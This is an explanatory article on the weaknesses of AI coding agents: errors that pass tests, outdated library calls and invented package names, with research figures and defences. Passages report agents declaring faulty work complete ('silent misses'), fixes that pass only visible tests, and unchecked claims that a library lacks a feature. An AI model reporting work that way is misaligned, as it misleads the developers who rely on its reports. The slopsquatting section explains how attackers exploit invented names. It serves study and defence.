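# The limits of AI coding assistants: outdated knowledge, design errors and false fixes

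## How coding assistants work and which of their errors stay hidden

An AI coding assistant is a program that writes or changes software using a large language model, a statistical model trained on very large amounts of text and code. *Agentic Software Engineering* (Hassan, Li and colleagues, 2025) sorts these tools by how much of the work they do. Autocomplete, at the lowest level, predicts the next few characters a programmer will type. Tools such as the first GitHub Copilot turn a description of one function into a finished block of code. Coding agents, such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, take a goal for a whole project, plan the steps and make the changes.

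Software suits AI coding assistants partly because it gives quick, measurable feedback on whether a program runs and passes its tests. Current agents usually fix mistakes that produce an error message before anyone sees them, so the mistakes left in the finished code are mostly ones that produce no error message.

### How a model produces code

A language model works on tokens, whole numbers that stand for short pieces of text. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026), an OpenAI engineer's account of Codex, describes how the software around the model collects the instructions and everything that has happened so far into one text, the prompt, and converts it to tokens. The model then produces new tokens one at a time, and the software converts them back into text.

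The model chooses each token based on its training and the prompt. During training, developers adjust the model's internal numbers until it predicts existing text and code well, then adjust them further to favour answers that people approve of or that pass automatic tests. Training covers nothing published after the cutoff date. If the prompt includes project files that use "members" to mean customers, the new code will very likely do the same.

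This procedure has no step for looking up whether a function exists or asking the user what a word meant. A model can write out its reasoning about its own draft, which catches many slips, but that reasoning draws on the same two sources, so any fact missing from both has to come from outside.

### From chat assistant to coding agent

A chat assistant only produces text, so the user copies out the code, runs it, and pastes back any error message. According to Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*, Claude Code differs because it has tools, which are operations the model can request, such as reading a file, editing it, running a command, or searching the web. A program called the harness offers these tools to the model and carries out its requests.

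On each pass through the loop, the model's output contains either a tool request or only a message to the user. If it contains a request, the harness carries it out, adds the result to the end of the prompt and queries the model again. If it contains only a message, the loop ends and, as Bolin puts it, control returns to the user. Generated text therefore marks the job as finished. According to Anthropic's *Loop engineering*, in ordinary use the model stops when it judges that it has completed the task. A harness can run further checks at that point, but only if someone has set them up.

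The prompt also has a maximum length, the context window, and a long run can fill it. The harness then replaces the older part of the conversation with a summary. Anthropic warns in its developer documentation that specific instructions from early in the conversation may be lost when this happens. A condition the user stated in the first message can therefore disappear mid-run without an error message.

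### One run, step by step

Suppose a tennis club's booking website is a small Python program, kept in a repository, a project folder that records every change. The program uses pandas, a library (code written for other programs to reuse) that handles tables of data. The functions pandas offers, with the arguments they accept, form its API. One function, `to_csv`, turns a table into a file that a spreadsheet program can open. The maintainers of pandas publish it in numbered versions, and the club has version 1.5 installed. They distribute it as a package, a bundle that an install command fetches by name from a public registry.

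The club's treasurer wants a new feature and hands it to a coding agent.

1. The treasurer asks that members be able to download their bookings for a season as a spreadsheet file, with the fees added up.
2. The model requests a search for the word "bookings". The harness returns a list of files, and the model asks to read two of them.
3. The model writes a new function in a new file, together with a test: a few lines of code that call the function and compare its result with an expected one.
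4. The agent runs all the project's tests.
5. Python stops with the message `NameError: name 'pd' is not defined`. The new file uses pandas, under its customary short name `pd`, without the import line that loads it.
6. The message is now part of the prompt, and the usual fix is a very familiar pattern. The agent adds `import pandas as pd` and runs the tests again. They all pass.
7. The model writes that it has added the export and that all tests pass. This message requests no tool, so the run is over.

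The set of changes is called a patch. If the agent submits the patch to the website's maintainers to review and merge, it becomes a pull request. The maintainers may also withhold some tests, called hidden tests, so that the agent cannot shape its code to fit them.

Suppose the agent had also changed the existing function that loads bookings, so that it lists the newest first. The club's reminder email treats the first booking on the list as the next one, so it would start naming the wrong day. This is a regression, a change that breaks something that worked before. A test of the email would expose it at step 4, but without one, the club would first notice the problem when a member turned up on the wrong court.

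Recorded runs follow the same course when they go well. *Beyond Resolution Rates* (Mehtiyev and Assunção, 2026) analyses 9,374 runs and compares two in which agents with the same harness worked on the same one-line bug in Django, a Python framework for websites. Claude 4 Sonnet browsed the code, reproduced the bug, made one edit, and ran several checks before submitting. The older GPT-4 found the right file but edited it repeatedly, producing 28 syntax errors (code that Python cannot read), and never ran the project's tests. The two runs took about the same number of steps, 37 and 36. An error message is useful only to a model that can act on it, and models have become much better at doing so.

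### How researchers measure agents, and what agents can do

Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) set the standard format for such measurements in *SWE-bench*. They started from about 90,000 pull requests to 12 popular Python projects and kept those that the maintainers had merged, that resolved an issue (a user's bug report or feature request), and that changed the project's tests. They then ran those tests without and with the rest of the pull request, and kept only cases where at least one test went from failing to passing. This left 2,294 tasks.

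In each task, the model receives the text of the issue, which averages 195 words, and the repository as it stood at the time, which averages 438,000 lines of code. It must produce a patch without seeing the tests that came with the original fix. The graders apply the patch and run the fail-to-pass tests, which check the new behaviour, along with a median of 51 other tests, which check that earlier behaviour still works. The task counts as resolved only if every test passes, with no partial credit, but some wrong patches still pass them all.

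The best model of 2023, Claude 2, resolved 1.96% of SWE-bench tasks. Most later results are for SWE-bench Verified, a subset of 500 tasks that human reviewers had checked, so they are not strictly comparable. On that subset, Hassan and colleagues report 33% for GPT-4o in August 2024 and more than 70% for the leading agents by the middle of 2025. Mehtiyev and Assunção compared 19 agents from before March 2026, the best of which reached 79.2%.

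By late 2026, coding agents almost routinely complete a single, clearly specified request when the existing code is sound. Cuadron and Gupta (2026), in *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, gave ten agents requests reconstructed from the histories of 140 Python projects, and the agents completed about 95% of them when they started from working code. Many of these projects are small, and for half the requests the developers' own version changed no more than 73 lines. Agents succeed less often on larger requests. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *FeatureArc*, used requests whose reference solutions change a median of 426 lines, in four programming languages. Claude Opus 5.5 got the first version of a feature right in 83.6% of cases, and the average over ten agents was 62.7%. Developers already rely on agents to write code. Wang and colleagues cite a collection of 13,000 real working sessions,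 and in 37% of them agents wrote virtually all the code that the developers kept.

### Errors that give a signal and errors that do not

After the second edit, the tennis club's new function reads as follows.

```
def export_bookings(member_id, season):
    table = pd.DataFrame(load_bookings(member_id))
    table = table[table["date"].dt.year == season]
    total = {"court": "Total", "fee": table["fee"].sum()}
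    table = table.append(total, ignore_index=True)
    return table.to_csv(index=False)
```

It runs, it produces a file, and its test passes. It also has four things wrong with it.

The third line keeps bookings whose calendar year equals the season. But the club's season runs from April to March, according to a file the agent never opened. The agent made the same mistake in its own test, which passes because it checks for a June 2025 booking in the 2025 results. A hidden test with a booking from February 2026 would fail.

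The fifth line adds the row of totals with `append`. The maintainers of pandas deprecated this call in version 1.4 (marked it for removal while it still worked) and removed it in version 2.0. The club uses version 1.5, where the call works but prints a warning that doesn't cause any test to fail. In version 2.0 the same line would have stopped the program, and the agent would probably have replaced it in the next step. Whether a mistake is noticed therefore depends as much on the environment the code runs in as on the mistake itself.

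The code never checks that `member_id` belongs to the logged-in user. If the number comes from the web address, a member who changes it can download someone else's bookings. Ordinary tests still pass, because they check that members get their own data. *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities* (2026) catalogues 170 confirmed security failures that tests miss in this way, and omitted protections are one of its three main categories.

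The fourth line is correct today. But the invoice page already has a function that adds up fees, and the agent wrote a second calculation instead of calling it. When the club introduces a discount for juniors, a programmer may well update one calculation and miss the other.

Running the code again does not reveal these errors. To find them, a reader needs the club's rules, the pandas release notes, a decision about who may see what, and some knowledge of the rest of the program.

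Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) make nearly the same distinction in *Failure as a Process*, which examines 1,794 recorded runs by command-line agents. They call a failure self-revealing if it shows in the agent's own behaviour, and specification-relative if an observer can recognise it only by comparing the work with the requirement it violates. To test this distinction, they had a separate model read the opening part of a run and judge whether it had already gone wrong beyond recovery. When given only the task's name, the model caught 38% of the failures that came from the environment, such as an outside obstacle that blocked the agent, and 3% of those in which the agent had ignored a stated requirement. When given the requirements, it caught 42% and 22%. The requirements therefore helped it catch many more failures of the second kind, though it still missed almost four in five.

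Visible errors were common in the same runs. In 71% of the successful runs, the agent recovered from at least one error. Successful and failed runs received error signals about equally often (74% and 72%), but the agent responded to at least one in time in 92% of the successes and only 37% of the failures. Because this compares finished runs, easier tasks may account for part of the gap. The models date from 2025, and no combination of model and harness passed more than 45% of the tasks.

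A command that fails without an error message can ruin an agent's whole run. In one case that Zhao and colleagues describe, GPT-5 ran a command to move into the project's folder. The command failed and printed nothing, and the agent carried on as if it had worked, building an entire website in the wrong place. The first error message appeared 21 steps later, when the agent tried to record its changes.

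Newer models have not closed this gap. In the experiment by Wang and colleagues, agents extended their own features, and nobody told them when an earlier stage had failed its hidden tests. In 94.9% of the stages that followed a failure, the agent's transcript showed no recognition of the earlier error. The transcript did show recognition in the other 50 stages, and the agent repaired the error in 34 of them. Three language models assigned these labels, and a human who checked 60 of them agreed with 56. Fifty stages is a small sample, and the errors that agents recognise may be easier to fix, but the figures suggest that the main difficulty is detecting errors rather than repairing them.

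Cuadron and Gupta call a submission a "silent miss" when the agent hands it in as complete but it fails the hidden tests. For nine of their ten models, the most common cause was that the agent broke behaviour the request had not asked to change. They conclude that agents are "only as reliable as the checks they can reach".

Rerunning the agent on the same task is a weak check because hidden errors often recur. *Confident and Wrong* (2026) compared the wrong patches that a model produced in five attempts at the same task and found them nearly identical, because the model had misread the issue the same way each time.

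## Checking that code fits the library version in use

The tennis club's `append` call would be a mistake in pandas 2.0. *LibEvoBench* (Cipollone, Titov and colleagues, 2026) calls this kind of mistake anachronistic, meaning that the call is right for some version of the library but not for the one in use. Nobody can find such a mistake by reading the code alone, because whether the line is correct depends on which version the project uses.

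### How a model comes to mix versions

The developers of PyTorch, a widely used machine learning library, have twice replaced its function for finding the best approximate solution to a set of equations with no exact one. They deprecated `torch.gels` in favour of `torch.lstsq` in version 1.2 (August 2019), then deprecated `torch.lstsq` in favour of `torch.linalg.lstsq` in version 1.9 (June 2021), according to *How and Why LLMs Use Deprecated APIs in Code Completion?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2024).

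Programs from 2018, 2020 and 2022 therefore tend to use three different names, and all three can end up in the same training data. Old calls also stay in use for a long time. Wang and colleagues cite an earlier finding that programmers eventually updated only 22% of outdated calls. The model is trained on all this code together, and most files don't record which version of the library was installed, so it learns that each name is plausible but much less about when each is right.

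Some version mistakes produce no error message. `torch.linalg.lstsq` takes its two main arguments in the opposite order from `torch.lstsq`. If a model writes the new name with the old order, the program can still run but solve the wrong equations.

A model can use both deprecated and current functions when it continues the same code several times. In *What Was Once Learned May Need to Be Unlearned*, Liu, He and colleagues (2026) give an example with five continuations. One used the deprecated `torch.norm`, one used its replacement `torch.linalg.norm`, and three used other functions. The researchers also tried to train three small models to stop using deprecated calls, which was considerably harder for functions deprecated after the model's training cutoff.

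The surrounding code also influences whether a model writes a deprecated call or its replacement. Wang and colleagues had seven models write the next line of 28,125 unfinished functions from public projects. The original programmer had used a deprecated call in 9,022 of these functions and its replacement in the rest. The models' rate of deprecated calls differed significantly between the two groups. One of the models, GPT-3.5, wrote the deprecated version in 37.4% of its calls, though these models are now several years old.

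Three situations lead to a mismatch:

- The library changed after the training cutoff. The model has never seen the new function.
- The library changed before the cutoff, but programmers had written little code for the new version by then. The model has seen the new function, but the old one far more often.
- The project has stayed on an old version, and the model writes code for a newer one. The pandas developers added a `map` function for whole tables in version 2.1, for example, so an agent that uses it in the club's program gets an error.

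Cipollone and colleagues examined about 70,000 files in which GitHub projects list the libraries they need, and found that many projects were fixed to versions several years old. Programmers fix, or "pin", a version because upgrading a library can break the code that depends on it.

### What LibEvoBench measured

Cipollone and colleagues tested how well models distinguish between library versions. They used 29 versions of three libraries: PyTorch, plus NumPy and SciPy, which handle numerical and scientific calculations. For each version, they recorded every public function and its signature, which lists the arguments the function accepts. They call a function stable if its signature is the same in all versions, and evolving if the developers added, removed or changed it between versions. Depending on the library, 33% to 71% of the functions are evolving.

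The test has about 125,000 questions. Some show real code from GitHub with one call missing. Others describe a function, and the model must name it. For example, the function in `scipy.fft` that computes the inverse fast Hankel transform is `ifht`. In the rest, the model is given a function's name and a library version and must give the complete signature. The 13 models had no tools, so they could not open the library, search the web or run code. In the main experiment, they also answered without writing out their reasoning first.

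Because the researchers had a nearly complete list of functions for every version, a program could sort the wrong answers automatically:

- An invalid answer is a real function in the right version, but not the one the code needs.
- An anachronistic answer exists only in other versions.
- An unknown answer appears in none of the versions, so the model has probably made it up. (Models also make up the names of whole packages, which attackers can exploit.)

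The table shows average scores over all the types of question, out of 100, for six of the models.

| Model | Stable functions | Evolving functions | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 92.0 | 86.4 | 5.6 |
| GPT-5.5 | 92.3 | 86.1 | 6.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 89.3 | 82.4 | 6.9 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 87.8 | 78.5 | 9.3 |
| Qwen3.5 397B | 80.2 | 68.9 | 11.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | 84.3 | 71.7 | 12.6 |

Cipollone and colleagues report a loss of 5 to 10 points for GPT-5.5 and Sonnet 4.6. Both models date from the first half of 2026, and stronger ones have appeared since. The loss more than halved between GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4 but did not shrink further with GPT-5.5.

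The models did about equally well on stable functions whatever the version, while on evolving functions they did nearly as well for old versions and progressively worse for newer ones. For Sonnet 4.6 on PyTorch, the gap between stable and evolving functions grew from 5.6 points in the oldest version to 11.5 in the newest. When the model could reason before answering, its scores improved, but the gap still grew from 4.7 points to 10.9. The largest of three Qwen3.5 models scored much higher than the smallest, but its scores fell just as steeply from old versions to new ones. A smaller test with other libraries (Django, Transformers and aiohttp) showed the same effect.

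The decline is only partly due to versions being released after the models' training cutoffs. The researchers compared each version's release date with each model's cutoff. GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and Sonnet 4.6 have cutoffs later than all 29 versions, yet the gap still widened for them. For models whose cutoff fell inside the range, scores on evolving functions dropped by 4.8 points across versions released before the cutoff, and by a further 8.3 points after it. Cipollone and colleagues attribute the decline to how much code programmers had written for each version by the time of training. This fits the pattern, since every new version starts with very little code, but they could not inspect the training data to confirm it. A cutoff later than a library's release date is therefore weak evidence that the model knows that release well.

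When the models had to choose a function, they rarely chose one from the wrong version of the library. For GPT-5.5, such answers made up at most 1.1% in any library. Most wrong answers were other real functions or invented ones. The researchers warn that this does not show that the models know the versions apart, because a model without that knowledge tends to fall back on familiar functions that work in most versions. The models mixed up versions more often when listing a function's arguments. For functions whose signatures had changed, 4% to 6% of the arguments GPT-5.5 listed belonged to another version, and the figure reached 14% for the weakest model.

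Cipollone and colleagues also compared prompts with and without the library version, and found that stating it made almost no difference to whether the models chose the right function. However, this comparison covered only the choice of function, where version mix-ups were already rare. The questions about arguments always stated the version, so they can't show whether stating it helps.

Giving the model a description of the missing function raised accuracy by 10 to 20 points. This is a poor estimate of what an agent would gain by looking the function up, although the paper presents it as a gain from documentation. The description left out the function's name and arguments, which real documentation would supply. But it also told the model what the programmer wanted to do, which is not always clear from unfinished code.

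Cipollone and colleagues argue that results without tools still matter for coding agents, which do have tools, because an agent writes hundreds of calls per file from memory in a single pass and consults documentation only when it detects a gap in its knowledge. If it doesn't detect that a function has changed, it won't check, and the familiar function it uses instead often still runs. In a further experiment, the researchers offered Sonnet 4.6 a web search tool for 16,444 of the missing-call questions, each of which stated the version. The model never used the tool, though its instructions to output only the missing code may have discouraged it from searching.

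### Whether agents open the library

*Can Agents Design Libraries for Agents?* (Orlanski, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) recorded what agents do when a library's source code, examples and documentation are on the same computer. The agents solved 242 programming problems with 15 established libraries, including pandas. One agent, which ran on GPT-5.6 Luna, an inexpensive OpenAI model from 2026, was given a short prompt that asked it only to use the library and write little code. In 24% of its attempts, it opened none of the library's files, and in another 24% it only listed the files or printed the version number.

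Luna skipped the files only for well-known libraries, including pandas, in 76% of whose attempts it did so. When Luna skipped the files, the finished program still used the library in 92% of attempts. Luna wrote that code from memory without checking it, though its memory may well have been correct.

Agents that did look mostly searched for names they already expected. Between 64% and 87% of their search terms looked like names in code, and only 16% to 20% shared a word with the task. A search like this can confirm a function the model remembers but is unlikely to find one the model has never seen.

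Simply telling the agent to read the examples and documentation first reduced the share of attempts in which it never opened the library from 24% to zero. With the short prompt, the agent never came across 36% of the library functions and other components that an expert's solution used, but it missed only 5% with a more detailed one. The detailed prompt also led to considerably simpler programs, though they passed about the same share of tests, 84.5% against 85.9%. These test results are little help in judging version errors, because an agent could solve every problem without the library and could also run its code and fix whatever failed.

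### What documentation and test runs recover

*GitChameleon 2.0* (Misra, Islah and colleagues, 2026) measures version errors by running the code that models write. It contains 328 short Python problems, each based on a documented change in one of 26 libraries. Each prompt states a library version, and hidden tests run the answer with that version installed. The versions date from 2014 to 2023, so most of the models were probably trained on them and mainly had to avoid mixing them up.

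The strongest older models, such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, solved 48% to 51% of the problems. The newer Gemini 3 Flash solved 55.2%. In one failed attempt, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's program stopped with an error because it used `app.json.encoder`, which no longer exists in version 3.0 of Flask, a library for building websites.

Misra and colleagues then gave the models passages from the library's documentation, which raised GPT-4.1's score from 48.5% to 58.5%. When it instead saw the result of a visible test and could correct its answer, it reached 63.4%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet gained even more from correcting its answers this way, rising from 48.8% to 65.9%. But the models improved more on the visible test than on the hidden ones, so some corrections passed only the visible test. Running code also helped agents. One that used Claude 3.5 Sonnet and a web search tool solved 41.7% of the problems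 when it could not run its code and 55.3% when it could.

Documentation in the prompt can also conflict with what a model has learned. In *When LLMs Lag Behind*, Ashik, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this with 270 changes to Python libraries, all in versions released after December 2023. The 11 models had earlier knowledge cutoffs, and most were small by current standards. Each prompt described a change and asked for an example that used the updated function. The researchers recorded whether the model tried to follow the change and, if it did, whether the code ran.

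With only the description, 74.64% of answers were attempts to follow the change, and 42.55% of those attempts ran. With the function's full documentation, the figures were 92.87% and 66.36%. Attempts that ran therefore made up about 32% of all answers with only the description and about 62% with the documentation.

Even with the right documentation in the prompt, more than a third of the answers failed. Functions whose names, arguments or return values had changed were the hardest. With documentation, 58% of the answers that followed such a change ran, compared with about 77% when the task was to replace a deprecated function. Ashik and colleagues suggest that small changes to a familiar call conflict more strongly with what the model already knows. Asking the models to reason first and then check their code against the documentation raised the overall share of answers that ran from 66% to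 about 74%.

Wang and colleagues had earlier compared two ways to correct deprecated calls. Naming the replacement function in a note added to the prompt did not work well enough. The other method inserted the replacement's name directly into the code and had the model write only what came after it, which fixed more than 85% of the open models' deprecated calls. That method requires somebody to maintain a list of old functions and their replacements.

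The content of the documentation also matters. *NovelAPIBench* (Liu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) tested a small model, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, on 1,670 tasks it had failed three times without help. The model solved 43.0% of them when given the function's name and signature, 67.2% with usage examples, and 71.4% with all the available information, including the function's source code. Adding the signature to the examples made little difference when the function was new, but raised the score from 61.2% to 71.4% when an existing function had changed. The five other models in the study also did better with examples than with signatures.

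In those tests, the model received information about only the right function. When a search program instead picked five entries from a larger collection, the model did worse, even when the right entry was among the five.

These experiments mostly used models far weaker than those in current agents, so their success rates are a poor guide to how well agents perform today. The experiments are more useful for comparing remedies. LibEvoBench suggests that the underlying problem had shrunk by early 2026 but not disappeared.

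### A procedure for checking versions

1. **Supply documentation for the installed version.** Library websites often show the newest version first, which is the wrong one for a pinned project. Include usage examples, and add the signature if the function has changed. The results from Liu and colleagues favour a few relevant pages over a large collection. Tell the agent to read them before it writes any code, since it may otherwise rely on memory.

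2. **Run the code against the installed version.** In GitChameleon 2.0, GPT-4.1 gained more from a test result than from documentation. But a test run is only informative about the versions it used. An agent that sets up its own copy of the project may install the newest release of each library if no file pins an older one. The command `pip freeze` prints the versions that are actually installed, and a reviewer can compare them with those on the live system. A test run exposes missing functions and rejected arguments. It exposes swapped arguments in `torch.linalg.lstsq` only if a test checks the numerical result.

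3. **Treat deprecation warnings as failures.** Python's `-W error` option turns every warning into an error. With this option, the club's `append` call would have failed in the agent's first complete test run, and the agent could have replaced it with `pandas.concat`, which works in both 1.5 and 2.0. A narrower setting that covers only the category `DeprecationWarning` would have missed the call, because pandas announces this removal with a `FutureWarning`. In an older project that already prints many warnings, it is more practical to compare the warnings before and after the patch.

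Researchers use the same rule for grading. Wu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Environment-Aware Code Generation*, grade code under a lenient setting that accepts deprecated calls if they work and a strict one that accepts only supported functions. They also found that models were better at moving working code to other library versions than at writing new code for those versions. An agent therefore has a good chance of repairing an outdated call once a warning has identified it. The check still misses some outdated calls, because a warning appears only if the library's developers have added one and a test runs the call.

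4. **Ask whether a newer function or service exists.** If the agent writes fifty lines of its own because it doesn't know that the library now does the job, the code may pass every test. The agent's claim that a library lacks something is not reliable either. Orlanski and colleagues examined 150 attempts by hand and found that only 22% to 38% of such claims followed a search for the missing feature.

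In one attempt, GPT-5.6 Luna, on its lowest reasoning setting, searched the files of the text-search library Tantivy for "Stemmer", a tool that reduces words to their stems so that "running" also matches "run". The agent had limited the output to 100 lines, which cut off the relevant part, so it concluded that the library had no stemmer. Its program scored 0 out of 100. All six attempts on higher settings used the built-in stemmer and scored between 79 and 96. It is therefore worth asking the agent where it looked. A service launched after the training cutoff will not be in the library's files, so requests involving services should explicitly include a web search.

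## Checking that the packages it names exist

Besides using outdated functions, models also name packages that nobody has published, which researchers call package hallucination. *Importing Phantoms* (Krishna, Galinkin and colleagues, 2025) describes a programmer who asks for Python code that makes a password safe to store. The model's answer begins with `import securehashlib`, a plausible name for a package that does not exist.

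When a programmer or an agent tries to install such a package, the command normally fails with an error. But if someone has published a package under the invented name, the command succeeds, and installing a Python package can run its author's code before anyone starts the program that was supposed to use it.

### How a model comes to invent a name

A model writes package names without checking them against the registry. Package names follow loose conventions, so an invented name can be as likely a continuation of the code as a real one.

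In Python, the name in an `import` line often differs from the name in the install command. Programs import the image library OpenCV with `import cv2`, but the command to install it is `pip install opencv-python`. Program files contain only the import name, which a model may copy into an install command. *PackMonitor* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Protocol Buffers, a data format from Google. Programs import it as `google.protobuf`, and a model may suggest installing `google-protobuf`, which did not exist on PyPI, the public registry of Python packages. The real package is `protobuf`.

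Other invented names look like blends of real ones. One model produced `react-codeshift`, which combines parts of the names of two real JavaScript tools, `jscodeshift` and `react-codemod`. Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, suggests two reasons why models from different companies invent the same names. The models learn from the same tutorials, some of which refer to a package by an informal name, and they extend naming conventions too far. For example, programmers can import the `@ember/service` module of the web framework Ember but can't install it separately, because it comes inside Ember's main package.

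An invented name can also spread through copying. Charlie Eriksen, a researcher at the security company Aikido, found one such name, `react-codeshift`, in 237 GitHub repositories. It was in instruction files for agents, which people had copied, adapted and translated without checking the name. In January 2026 Eriksen registered it on npm, the public registry for JavaScript packages, to keep attackers from doing so. Eriksen reports in *Agent Skills Are Spreading Hallucinated npx Commands* that the empty package soon had downloads, some of them from agents following those instructions.

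### How an attacker can exploit an invented name

An attacker can find a package name that models tend to invent, publish a malicious package under it, and wait for a model to suggest the name to somebody else. Seth Larson of the Python Software Foundation coined the word "slopsquatting" for this attack, according to *Bayesian-Calibrated Detection of Hallucinated Package Imports in AI-Assisted Code* (2026). The attacker needs no access to the victim's computer or to the model's developer. Anyone with an email address can publish on PyPI or npm, and neither registry reviews first-time uploads.

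The attack works only if models invent the same package names repeatedly. Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Package Hallucinations* by giving models the same prompts ten more times. About 45% of the invented names came back every time, and about 60% came back at least once.

There is clear evidence that people try to install packages that never existed. A researcher registered the invented name `huggingface-cli` with an empty package, without promoting it. According to tianpan.co's *The Package Your Agent Hallucinated Now Exists* (2026), the package received tens of thousands of downloads, and its install command appeared in the documentation of an Alibaba project.

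The evidence of deliberate attacks is weaker, because it is rarely clear why an attacker chose a particular package name. Aikido describes a malicious npm package called `unused-imports`, which a model might suggest in place of the genuine `eslint-plugin-unused-imports`, but calls it only a potential case of slopsquatting. *Près de 800 paquets npm malveillants exploitent les hallucinations des IA* (Loupia, 2026) reports that attackers published nearly 800 malicious packages on npm within 48 hours, using the kind of names that models invent. The packages' code ran when a program imported them, so blocking installation scripts would not have stopped it.

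### How often models invent packages

Spracklen and colleagues had 16 models from 2023 and 2024 write 576,000 samples of Python and JavaScript code. They collected the package names from any install commands in the answers. They also asked each model which packages its code needed and which ones could help with the original question. They then checked every name against lists of the packages on PyPI and npm. On average, 5.2% of the packages that commercial models named did not exist, compared with 21.7% for open models, which anyone can download and run. Together the models invented 205,474 different names.

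Churilov repeated the experiment in April 2026, with the same prompts and five newer models, and collected 199,840 answers. In earlier versions of the paper, Churilov compared the package names with lists from 2025. For the November 2026 version, Churilov instead queried each live registry in two ways, in two rounds at least 12 hours apart, and counted a name as invented only if no such package had existed when the model produced it. That version also no longer counts correct `import` lines, such as `import cv2`, as errors. These changes lowered every model's rate of invented names by about a fifth.

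| Model | Invented names, % of package mentions | Answers with an invented name, % of generations | Answers without usable code, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.63 | 2.34 | 1.27 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.09 | 2.75 | 18.77 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.77 | 3.39 | 8.11 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 4.80 | 2.66 | 1.97 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 5.02 | 2.15 | 31.51 |

The rate per mention is the share of package names in a model's answers that are invented. The rate per generation is the share of all answers, including those that name no package, that contain at least one invented name. Claude Haiku 4.5 produced 1,098 invented mentions, and its rate per mention of 3.63% implies about 30,000 mentions in 39,969 answers. Its rate per generation is lower than its rate per mention because it averaged fewer than one mention per answer.

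GPT-5.4-mini has the highest rate per mention and the lowest per generation, mainly because it returned no usable code for almost a third of the prompts. Published studies don't always use the same measure. Krishna and colleagues report rates as shares of prompts, so their 3.52% for GPT-4o in Python is not comparable with the 5.2% that Spracklen and colleagues found.

Per mention, the 2026 models named nonexistent packages about as often as GPT-4 Turbo, the best model of 2024, which had a rate of 3.59%. The rate for the open model, DeepSeek V3.2, was no longer unusual. Churilov tested no small open models, ran GPT-5.4-mini on its lowest reasoning setting, and gave none of the models tools. The prompts had also been public since January 2025, so the models may have seen them in training, which would make the rates look too low.

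Some other studies have overstated how often models invent package names. Djire, Barr and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code*, point out that modules such as `math` come with Python and so don't appear on PyPI. Counting them as invented raised the Python rate in their tests by up to 9.4 percentage points. Churilov checked for this error and found no such modules among the names counted as invented.

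All five models invented the same 104 names, 88 for Python and 16 for JavaScript. A malicious package published under one of these names could reach users of all four companies that make these models. But the registries already block some of the names. For example, four of the JavaScript names begin with a prefix that npm reserves for the Ember organisation.

By November 2026, about six months after the experiment, people had registered 25 of the 2,282 names the models had invented, or about 1%. At least one of these packages contained malware. Churilov did not inspect the contents of most of the others, and researchers also register such names to protect them. A list of the 104 names common to all five models had been public by mistake since 30 April, but only one of them had been registered. Publication therefore had no visible effect, though the groups were too small to reveal a modest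 one. The models also suggested at least 23 names under which the registries had previously found and removed malware.

### From a rate to a risk

Suppose that 4% of package mentions are invented and that a job involves ten mentions. If the mentions are independent, the chance that all ten packages exist is 0.96¹⁰, or about 66%, so the chance of at least one invented name is about 34%.

In practice, invented names cluster, so the mentions are not independent. In the tests by Liu and colleagues, the older model CodeLlama named 1,004 packages in 1,000 answers. Of these, 63 did not exist, and they appeared in only 27 answers. At the same average rate, clustering therefore affects fewer jobs than independent mentions would, but some of those jobs contain several invented names.

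The risk also depends on the task. In Churilov's experiment, the rates per mention were 2.3% and 3.1% for the two sets of questions from the programming site Stack Overflow, and 4.8% and 5.4% for the two sets that a model had written. In *Names Can Hurt*, Raj and Sahu (2026) tested Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, with a program that flagged suspicious package names and asked the model to try again. On 20 routine data-processing requests, every job ended without a flagged name. On the 30 requests most likely to provoke inventions, 73% still had one after the retry. An agent that works on an existing project may need no new packages. The tennis club's export, for instance, uses only pandas, which the club has already installed.

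An agent can also learn that a package doesn't exist by trying to install it and seeing the command fail. *Slopsquatting*, a report by the security company Trend Micro, describes an agent that tried to fix an error by installing `starlette-reverse-proxy`. The package did not exist, so the command failed. If an attacker had published a package under that name, the install could have given the attacker control of the computer, with no error to signal a problem.

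Since 4% of mentions are invented and somebody later registered 1% of the invented names, about one mention in 2,500 is both. This estimate is rough because it assumes that people register common inventions no more often than rare ones. Many of the registered packages may also be harmless. The estimate leaves out names that already belonged to the wrong package or a malicious one, because Churilov did not count a name as invented if any package with that name existed.

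### What each defence catches

Looking up a package in the registry catches only names that nobody has registered, and the install command would have failed for these anyway. Schipper (2026), in *Slopsquatting*, looked up four names that a research paper had listed as invented and found all four on PyPI. One was `tabula`, which a model may suggest for extracting tables from PDF files. That package formats text tables and was last released in 2012. The PDF tool is `tabula-py`.

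About half of Raj and Sahu's 179 flags were for names already on PyPI. They did not check each package by hand, and some may be legitimate, such as `taskgraph`, which belongs to Mozilla. A lookup can also raise false alarms if the names come from `import` lines, as they did in earlier versions of Churilov's paper.

**Checking age, downloads and other metadata** can stop a package that an attacker has just published. Raj and Sahu trained a classifier on ten features of a package's name and registry entry. Simply flagging any package with neither a listed maintainer nor a link to a GitHub page worked just as well. However, most of the test sets contained fewer than ten bad packages, and the researchers didn't test whether an attacker could pass by filling in the missing details. Their classifier also tends to flag genuine new packages.

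Age and popularity can also make the wrong package look safe. `tabula` is old enough to pass any age check, and `huggingface-cli` had tens of thousands of downloads because models kept recommending it.

**Approved lists.** A list of approved packages is much stronger if a person has examined each one, because it then blocks an unfamiliar name even if a package with that name exists in the registry. A copy of the registry's index contains every malicious package that has not yet been removed, which is why Spracklen and colleagues warn against relying on such lists. But somebody has to examine each new package, and attackers can supply convincing documentation and a fake project page. A project can also record a hash of each package, a fingerprint of its exact contents. This prevents later installs from using altered files, but it doesn't help if the project chose the wrong package to begin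 with.

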